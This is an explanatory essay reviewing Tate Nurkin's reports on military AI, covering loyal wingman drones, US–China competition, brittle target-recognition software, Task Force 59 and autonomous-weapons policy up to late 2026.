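In August 2020 an AI agent from the company Heron Systems beat a human F-16 pilot in five simulated dogfights. The dogfights were the final round of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. Nurkin called the result an important step for advanced autonomous systems and said it had direct implications for how people and machines would fight together.

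The result belongs under perception, processing and cognition because it is evidence that software can choose maneuvers quickly enough to beat a trained pilot. It is weaker evidence about perception, since a simulator can give the agent exact information that a real aircraft would have to gather with imperfect sensors. The agent also belongs under human and machine performance, because it could fly the aircraft while a pilot manages the wider mission, or serve as a practice opponent. It belongs under targeting and strike because it has to get into position and shoot. The cyber category covers whether an enemy could hack the software or deceive it with false data. The dogfights provide no evidence on this, or on whether a military could build and maintain the aircraft at a reasonable price.

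The framework divides one impressive result into several claims, which makes it easier to see which of them the trial supports. In the terms of the Japan report, Heron had demonstrated a technology. To turn it into a capability, an air force would still need tactics, training, maintenance and rules on when to let the agent fire.

Nurkin acknowledged that human-machine teaming could belong to the first two areas in the table and possibly to strike. If one program counts in three areas, nobody can add up programs or budgets by area to find out which revolution is moving fastest or which country leads it.

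### Demand in China, Japan, India and Australia

Nurkin thought China's military buildup was the main reason for new investment elsewhere in the region. China aimed, much as he had described in 2018, to disrupt an opponent's networks and to operate farther from home. Japan was responding to China and to North Korean missiles, and its aging population made uncrewed systems more attractive. India had disputed borders with China and Pakistan, was fighting extremism at home and wanted to import fewer weapons. In August 2020 it announced a gradual ban on importing 101 kinds of military equipment. Australia had shifted its attention from the Middle East to its own region and planned to spend 575 billion Australian dollars on defense over ten years.

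All four also had to consider "gray-zone" actions, which put pressure on a country in ways that would not usually bring a military response. For example, Chinese fishing and commercial vessels intimidate foreign ships. Such actions are hard to detect and attribute, which helps explain the demand for better sensors and for responses short of gunfire, such as jamming.

Nurkin drew heavily on government strategy papers, which are good evidence of what governments want others to believe about their priorities. His evidence on India's security concerns was less suitable, because he cited a strategy released by the Congress Party, which was then in opposition. The governments' resources also differed far more than their aims. Siegel (2021) wrote in *Foreseeing the future of warfare* that the analyst Rukmani Gupta, speaking at the report's launch, described "a ten times differential" between Chinese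 investment in communications and what other countries in the region might be spending.

Nurkin recommended that the United States and its partners adopt common standards and operating procedures, above all for electronic warfare and cyber operations, and train together more often. Allies who haven't coordinated may jam each other's radios or fail to pass on a warning in time. He also wanted them to cooperate on the safety and ethics of new technology, but didn't propose any rules or say how partners should settle disagreements. He and Rodriguez had made specific proposals in 2019 for research funding, standards and accountability.

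### Funding and Jopp's review

The French defense and electronics company Thales Group funded *The Five Revolutions*. Alan Pellegrini, the head of its North American business, sat on the Atlantic Council's board and helped open the launch event. The Council states that its authors are solely responsible for their analysis and that donors do not determine the conclusions. Nurkin did not recommend any company's products, and his argument was similar to his earlier writing. A large defense supplier could still expect to benefit from a report that encourages governments to invest in new military technology and buy compatible equipment.

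The German reviewer Heinz-Dieter Jopp found the report very helpful, especially on manufacturing and supply chains, but questioned the word "revolution". He compared it with the "revolution in military affairs", whose failure Nurkin had described in 2017, and with press coverage of the drones in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Jopp considered both developments evolutionary because their technologies had taken years or decades to develop and defenders could limit their effect with countermeasures and new tactics. In his view, such developments become revolutionary only for a country that has neglected research and new equipment for years.

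Slow development doesn't rule out a revolution in Nurkin's sense. He meant a large jump in what a military can do, which can come suddenly when engineers combine technologies that each took decades to mature. Jopp's point about countermeasures is more damaging, because an attacker gains little from a new missile that doubles the range of an attack if the defender soon learns to stop it. Nurkin didn't specify how large a jump must be or how long it must last. He also defined the five revolutions by what militaries were trying to achieve, so a program can qualify even if it fails. That allowed him to call all five areas revolutions in 2020, before anyone knew the results.

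## 2021 to 2026: human-machine teaming and the Pentagon's adoption of AI

A month after *The Five Revolutions*, Nurkin wrote about loyal wingmen, the aircraft most likely to use software like the program that won the dogfight trial. In *The importance of advancing loyal wingman technology* (2020), a December 21 commentary for Defense News, he argued that these aircraft, flying ahead as scouts, jammers or decoys, would let a few expensive fighters watch a larger area and attack more targets on each flight. He also thought they could ease pressure on the defense budget. A commission on US defense strategy had called for spending to grow 3 to 5 percent a year above inflation, which Nurkin thought unlikely even before the COVID-19 pandemic.

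For both claims he relied on a report by the Mitchell Institute, which belongs to an association that promotes American air power. Flight tests had so far produced little evidence. Nurkin considered Australia the most advanced US ally in this field, but its prototype had only taxied along a runway. He listed secure communications, better controls and displays, and pilots' trust in the software as unsolved problems.

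The gain from uncrewed aircraft has to come from missions that commanders would hesitate to give a human crew, such as flying into defenses that will probably shoot down half the aircraft. Nurkin's decoys would fly such missions. An uncrewed aircraft that does a crewed aircraft's job arguably changes little, because fighters already carry sensors, missiles and jammers, and drones that join existing formations still need bases, maintenance crews and data links. As he had in 2018, Nurkin stressed that operating concepts and training must change along with the technology, but he didn't say what an air force built around wingmen would look like.

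Nurkin thought that China was interested in wingmen but moving faster on swarms, and that Russia had made more progress on wingmen. That order looked different by December 2024, when the RUSI analyst Peter Layton said in *China’s ‘loyal wingman’ drones open new front in military competition with US* (2024) that wingmen gave Chinese manufacturers room to catch up with the US military. Nurkin's expectation that pilots would keep their place has held up better. Moscioni (2025) still expected the same division of labor in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*.

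### "Eye to Eye in AI" and the race with China

In May 2022 Nurkin returned to the wider competition in military AI with *Eye to Eye in AI* (Konaev and Nurkin 2022), in which he and Margarita Konaev compared American and Chinese programs and asked why the Pentagon was slow to use the technology. Konaev specialized in military AI and Russian military innovation at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

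Konaev and Nurkin took their main figure for China from researchers at Konaev's own center, who had reviewed 343 AI-related Chinese military contracts and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems and equipment. They wrote that this seemed to match the American military's AI budget. The comparison is rough, because public contracts leave out secret programs and spending doesn't measure how well the systems work.

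Konaev and Nurkin thought training was one of the two Chinese uses of AI that could do most to change the military balance. The PLA has no recent experience of a major war, and AI can give its officers and pilots a more demanding opponent in simulations. About 6 percent of the contracts, or roughly 20, were for simulation and training, including software for wargaming a conflict over Taiwan. In 2021 Chinese state media reported that the air force was using AI opponents in mock dogfights, much as the Americans had done the year before. Practice against a simulated enemy is useful, but a real enemy may behave in ways the simulation's designers did not expect.

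The other use was swarming. A Chinese institute reportedly launched 200 small attack drones from a light military truck in September 2020. In November 2021 the company Yunzhou Tech released a video of six uncrewed boats working together to drive off a crewed vessel. Konaev and Nurkin worried that boats like these could be used in a gray-zone dispute, where a government might hesitate to fire back for fear of escalation. Their evidence came mostly from state media, company demonstrations and an arms fair in Abu Dhabi that Nurkin attended in February 2022. None of this tested the drones against jamming, and neither had the 119-drone flight.

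Some American officials thought China had already won. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, resigned in September 2021 in protest at the Pentagon's slowness and later called China's victory "already a done deal." Konaev and Nurkin rejected this view as fatalistic but agreed that time was short. The Pentagon had more than 600 AI projects and was building a shared platform where its branches could develop and test software. Konaev and Nurkin also reported that most of its combat AI was still in development and not yet part of any specific weapon.

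Konaev and Nurkin therefore disagreed with Chaillan mostly about American potential. Chaillan's prediction for the next 20 years relied on China's larger population, which is a poor guide to the quality of a country's software. Konaev and Nurkin argued more convincingly that the outcome was not inevitable, but they gave little evidence about which military could use AI more effectively in 2022.

### Brittle software and three proposals

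Konaev and Nurkin were more specific about AI's limits at the time. They called it brittle, meaning that a system can work well in training and fail when conditions change. Their best example was a 2021 test of target-recognition software reported by Defense One. Given data from unfamiliar angles, the software was right only about 25 percent of the time, but it estimated its own accuracy at 90 percent.

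An enemy can also make a machine-learning system malfunction or reach the wrong conclusion by making small changes to its data or algorithm. For instance, a recognition program trained on tampered images might learn to mistake one kind of vehicle for another. Most such systems also can't explain their conclusions in a way people understand. An officer may be unable to check whether a program identified a tank by its shape or by the road behind it, and so may not discover brittleness or sabotage until the program picks a wrong target.

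These problems were already practical by September 2021, when Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall announced that the service had used AI for the first time in a live "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The software helped intelligence staff identify targets, and humans made the final decision. Konaev and Nurkin welcomed this as a milestone but warned that frequent errors combined with high confidence could lead to "grave outcomes" even when the software only advises.

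They made three recommendations. First, the Pentagon should put safe and trustworthy AI first by writing its ethical guidelines into requests for bids, testing systems in more varied conditions and protecting them against tampering. Second, it should explain its priorities to industry more clearly and train its buyers to use faster kinds of contract. In a survey of 250 technology leaders at defense organizations, only about a third saw significant value in AI for military logistics, one of the Pentagon's priorities. Third, the Pentagon should help small technology companies work with the large contractors that build and maintain most weapons. Many small companies win money for a prototype but run out of time or funds before the military pays for production.

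The people who would benefit from these proposals were close to the project. Accrete AI paid for it. Konaev and Nurkin consulted the company's founder, Prashant Bhuyan, and its chief technology officer for federal work, Brian Drake, who also reviewed drafts of the paper. Nurkin was a partner at One Defense, Rodriguez's firm. These ties are a reason to look for independent evidence that buying from smaller companies produces better military AI, which Konaev and Nurkin did not provide. The ties don't make the advice wrong, though, and the sections on faulty software don't read like marketing.

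### Humans, machines and what connects them

Nurkin's next paper was about the people who would have to use the software. He wrote *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) with Julia Siegel, who worked on defense at the Atlantic Council. It drew on workshops and interviews held between November 2022 and June 2023. The 20 named participants included military officers, research psychologists and AI specialists, but nobody from an organization that campaigns against autonomous weapons. Lockheed Martin funded the work, and the head of its F-16 program took part.

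Nurkin and Siegel wanted the Pentagon to include software with no physical form in human-machine teaming, although most discussions of the subject are about people and robots. They thought such software accounted for the great majority of cases. They divided every team into four equally important elements: the humans, the machines, the interactions between them and the interfaces through which they communicate.

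A sailor watching for smugglers illustrates the scheme. The machine is a program that picks out unusual ship movements, and the interface is the screen that displays them. The interaction is the routine by which the program raises an alarm and the sailor checks it, dismisses it or sends a patrol boat. However accurate the program is, it can still fail in this team if the screen buries an urgent alarm under 50 trivial ones, or if the sailor has stopped trusting the alarms.

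The definition is so broad that it covers both a planner using a chatbot and a commander directing an armed swarm, even though a machine error would have very different consequences in each case. Under it, a Pentagon official could count the installation of office software as rapid progress on human-machine teaming.

Nurkin and Siegel then described three uses. The first was fighting inside an A2/AD zone such as the one China has built in the western Pacific. Cheap drones could wear down the defenses, much as in Nurkin's 2018 account of swarms, while crewed aircraft stayed farther away. The drones could also carry supplies to troops whom a crewed transport couldn't reach safely.

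Nurkin and Siegel put the usual price of attritable aircraft, those a military can accept losing in combat, at $2 million to $20 million, and noted that experts disagree on whether this includes sensors and other equipment. The top of that range is higher than the $18 million Nurkin quoted in 2018 for a Reaper, the kind of drone that attritable aircraft are supposed to undercut. Replacing 100 lost aircraft at $2 million each would cost $200 million. Nurkin and Siegel said that production would have to keep up with expected losses but gave no estimate of either.

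The second use was interpreting information and choosing targets. The Pentagon wanted to connect sensors from all the services in one network, in which AI would identify targets and recommend weapons. Nurkin and Siegel admitted that this network was still largely a concept. They gave firmer examples from intelligence work, such as Ukrainian forces using AI to translate and analyze intercepted Russian radio messages. US Marine planners had tried large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in wargames. The organizers warned that the models invent facts that an untrained user could act on.

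The US Air Force tested machine advice more directly in its 2025 DASH experiments, in which software proposed responses to battlefield problems far faster than human planners did. Some of the software's early plans would not have worked, though the Air Force reported better results from a later round. These results support Nurkin and Siegel's claim about speed and their warning that somebody has to be able to recognize a bad plan. Checking plans takes time, so the commander saves less time than the software's speed suggests.

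### Task Force 59

The third use, keeping watch over large areas, had the most practical experience behind it. In September 2021 the US Navy's 5th Fleet in the Middle East set up Task Force 59 to try out uncrewed vessels and AI with its crews. Small boats collected data on passing ships, and software learned what normal traffic looked like from millions of data points. When a ship did something unusual, the software alerted a human, who decided whether to investigate. The fleet could then send its few crewed ships where they seemed most needed.

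Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the fleet's commander, said on a panel Nurkin moderated in February 2023 that each boat extended the surveillance network by 30 kilometers. The Army and Air Force soon created their own task forces in the region, and in April 2023 the Navy announced similar work around Latin America.

Nurkin and Siegel thought the task force succeeded partly because it tested equipment quickly in realistic conditions. But coverage alone is not enough for deterrence. They gave no figures for false alarms or for threats the boats had helped stop, and a smuggler who knows about the boats can try to behave like normal traffic. The Gulf in peacetime is also an easier test than a war with China, whose forces would try to sink the boats and cut their links.

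### Slow purchasing and too much or too little trust

Nurkin and Siegel blamed much of the delay on the Pentagon's "frozen middle", fairly senior officers and officials with little reason to take risks. They gave the example of a Navy algorithm for electronic warfare that the Army wanted, whose transfer was delayed for reasons unrelated to the technology. The Navy laboratory took nine months to approve the transfer. After 18 months, officials decided that the agreement between the two services' laboratories was inadequate, and the Army still didn't have the algorithm.

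They recommended more flexible purchasing, rewards for taking sensible risks and wider sharing between the services. They also thought officers could do more under existing rules. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, suggested asking whether a rule forbids an experiment or "it's simply never been tried before."

Trust was a different kind of obstacle because operators can have too much of it as well as too little. Nurkin and Siegel wanted people to learn where the software fails by trying to break it. They thought operators needed as much preparation as the machines. An operator who can't recognize an invented answer may follow it, while one who distrusts everything may interfere with a working system. People who share a machine also need rules for whose orders it follows when they disagree.

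Effective uncrewed systems could create new problems. An enemy facing a swarm might stop shooting at the drones and attack the people controlling them. Using an uncrewed vehicle to patrol a disputed border puts fewer soldiers at risk, but the other side may find it easier to shoot down a machine than to fire on a person. Nurkin and Siegel asked how many lost drones the United States would tolerate before responding, and suggested using wargames to explore such cases.

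### Autonomous weapons and human judgment

Nurkin and his co-authors argued in both papers that people should remain at the center of military AI. In 2022 Konaev and Nurkin wrote that most Pentagon projects were meant to support human decisions, and that greater autonomy in weapons raised serious legal and ethical questions about who controls lethal force and who is accountable for its use. They wanted weapons to comply with the laws of war and supported the Pentagon's five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They considered these commitments an advantage over China and Russia, but cited no evidence that the commitments affect which side allies or recruits choose.

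In the 2023 paper, Nurkin and Siegel raised questions more than they answered them. They asked when a machine's judgment might override a commander's, and how to weigh an AI system's mistakes in the kill chain against those humans already make. They considered existing laws, policies and a February 2023 US declaration on responsible military AI a useful foundation. Neither paper calls for a ban on autonomous weapons or a rule that a person must approve each attack. Putting humans "at the center" can mean approving every target, supervising a system that chooses its own, or setting its instructions hours in advance, and these give people very different amounts of control.

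Nurkin and Siegel also wanted the Pentagon to "shape the narrative" about military AI, partly because they thought fears of fully autonomous weapons had skewed some people's views. Better information would help correct false beliefs about what the military is building, but it would do little to persuade critics who understand the systems and object to letting any machine select a person to kill.

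The military can adopt systems faster and still test them when the delay comes from paperwork, as it did with the Navy's algorithm. Early trials can also serve both aims by exposing faults before the military buys thousands of copies. Konaev and Nurkin warned that fielding vulnerable systems just to "one-up" China would be counterproductive. They also wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life, because software keeps changing after delivery.

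The aims conflict when a test goes badly and a war seems close. A commander might want the target-recognition software that was right a quarter of the time because it had done better in other conditions. Nurkin and his co-authors didn't say what error rate should keep a weapon out of service, or who should have the authority to refuse it. They also complained about repeated reviews without separating those that catch dangerous faults from those that only cause delay. Without such limits, a Pentagon that rewarded speed could follow much of their advice on purchasing while neglecting their advice on safety.

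### Policy at the end of 2026

The 2023 paper remains Nurkin's fullest treatment of human-machine teaming. His firm's study of China's remote sensing followed in December 2024. China's industrial advantage has since become more apparent. The Cipher Brief puts China's share of the world's commercial drone production at about 70 percent, and reports that the PLA's official newspaper has described a "phased leap" in uncrewed combat technology. Whether or not the newspaper's claim is accurate, production capacity matters a great deal in a war that uses up thousands of drones.

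The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that a November 30 memo set a target of October 1, 2027, for the command to start work (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command could reduce the duplication between services that Nurkin and Siegel described. It could also spread a faulty system more widely if its leaders adopt one too early.

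On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin developing rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the American command and the experts both keep to schedule, the command will have been operating for about a year when the experts finish their draft.
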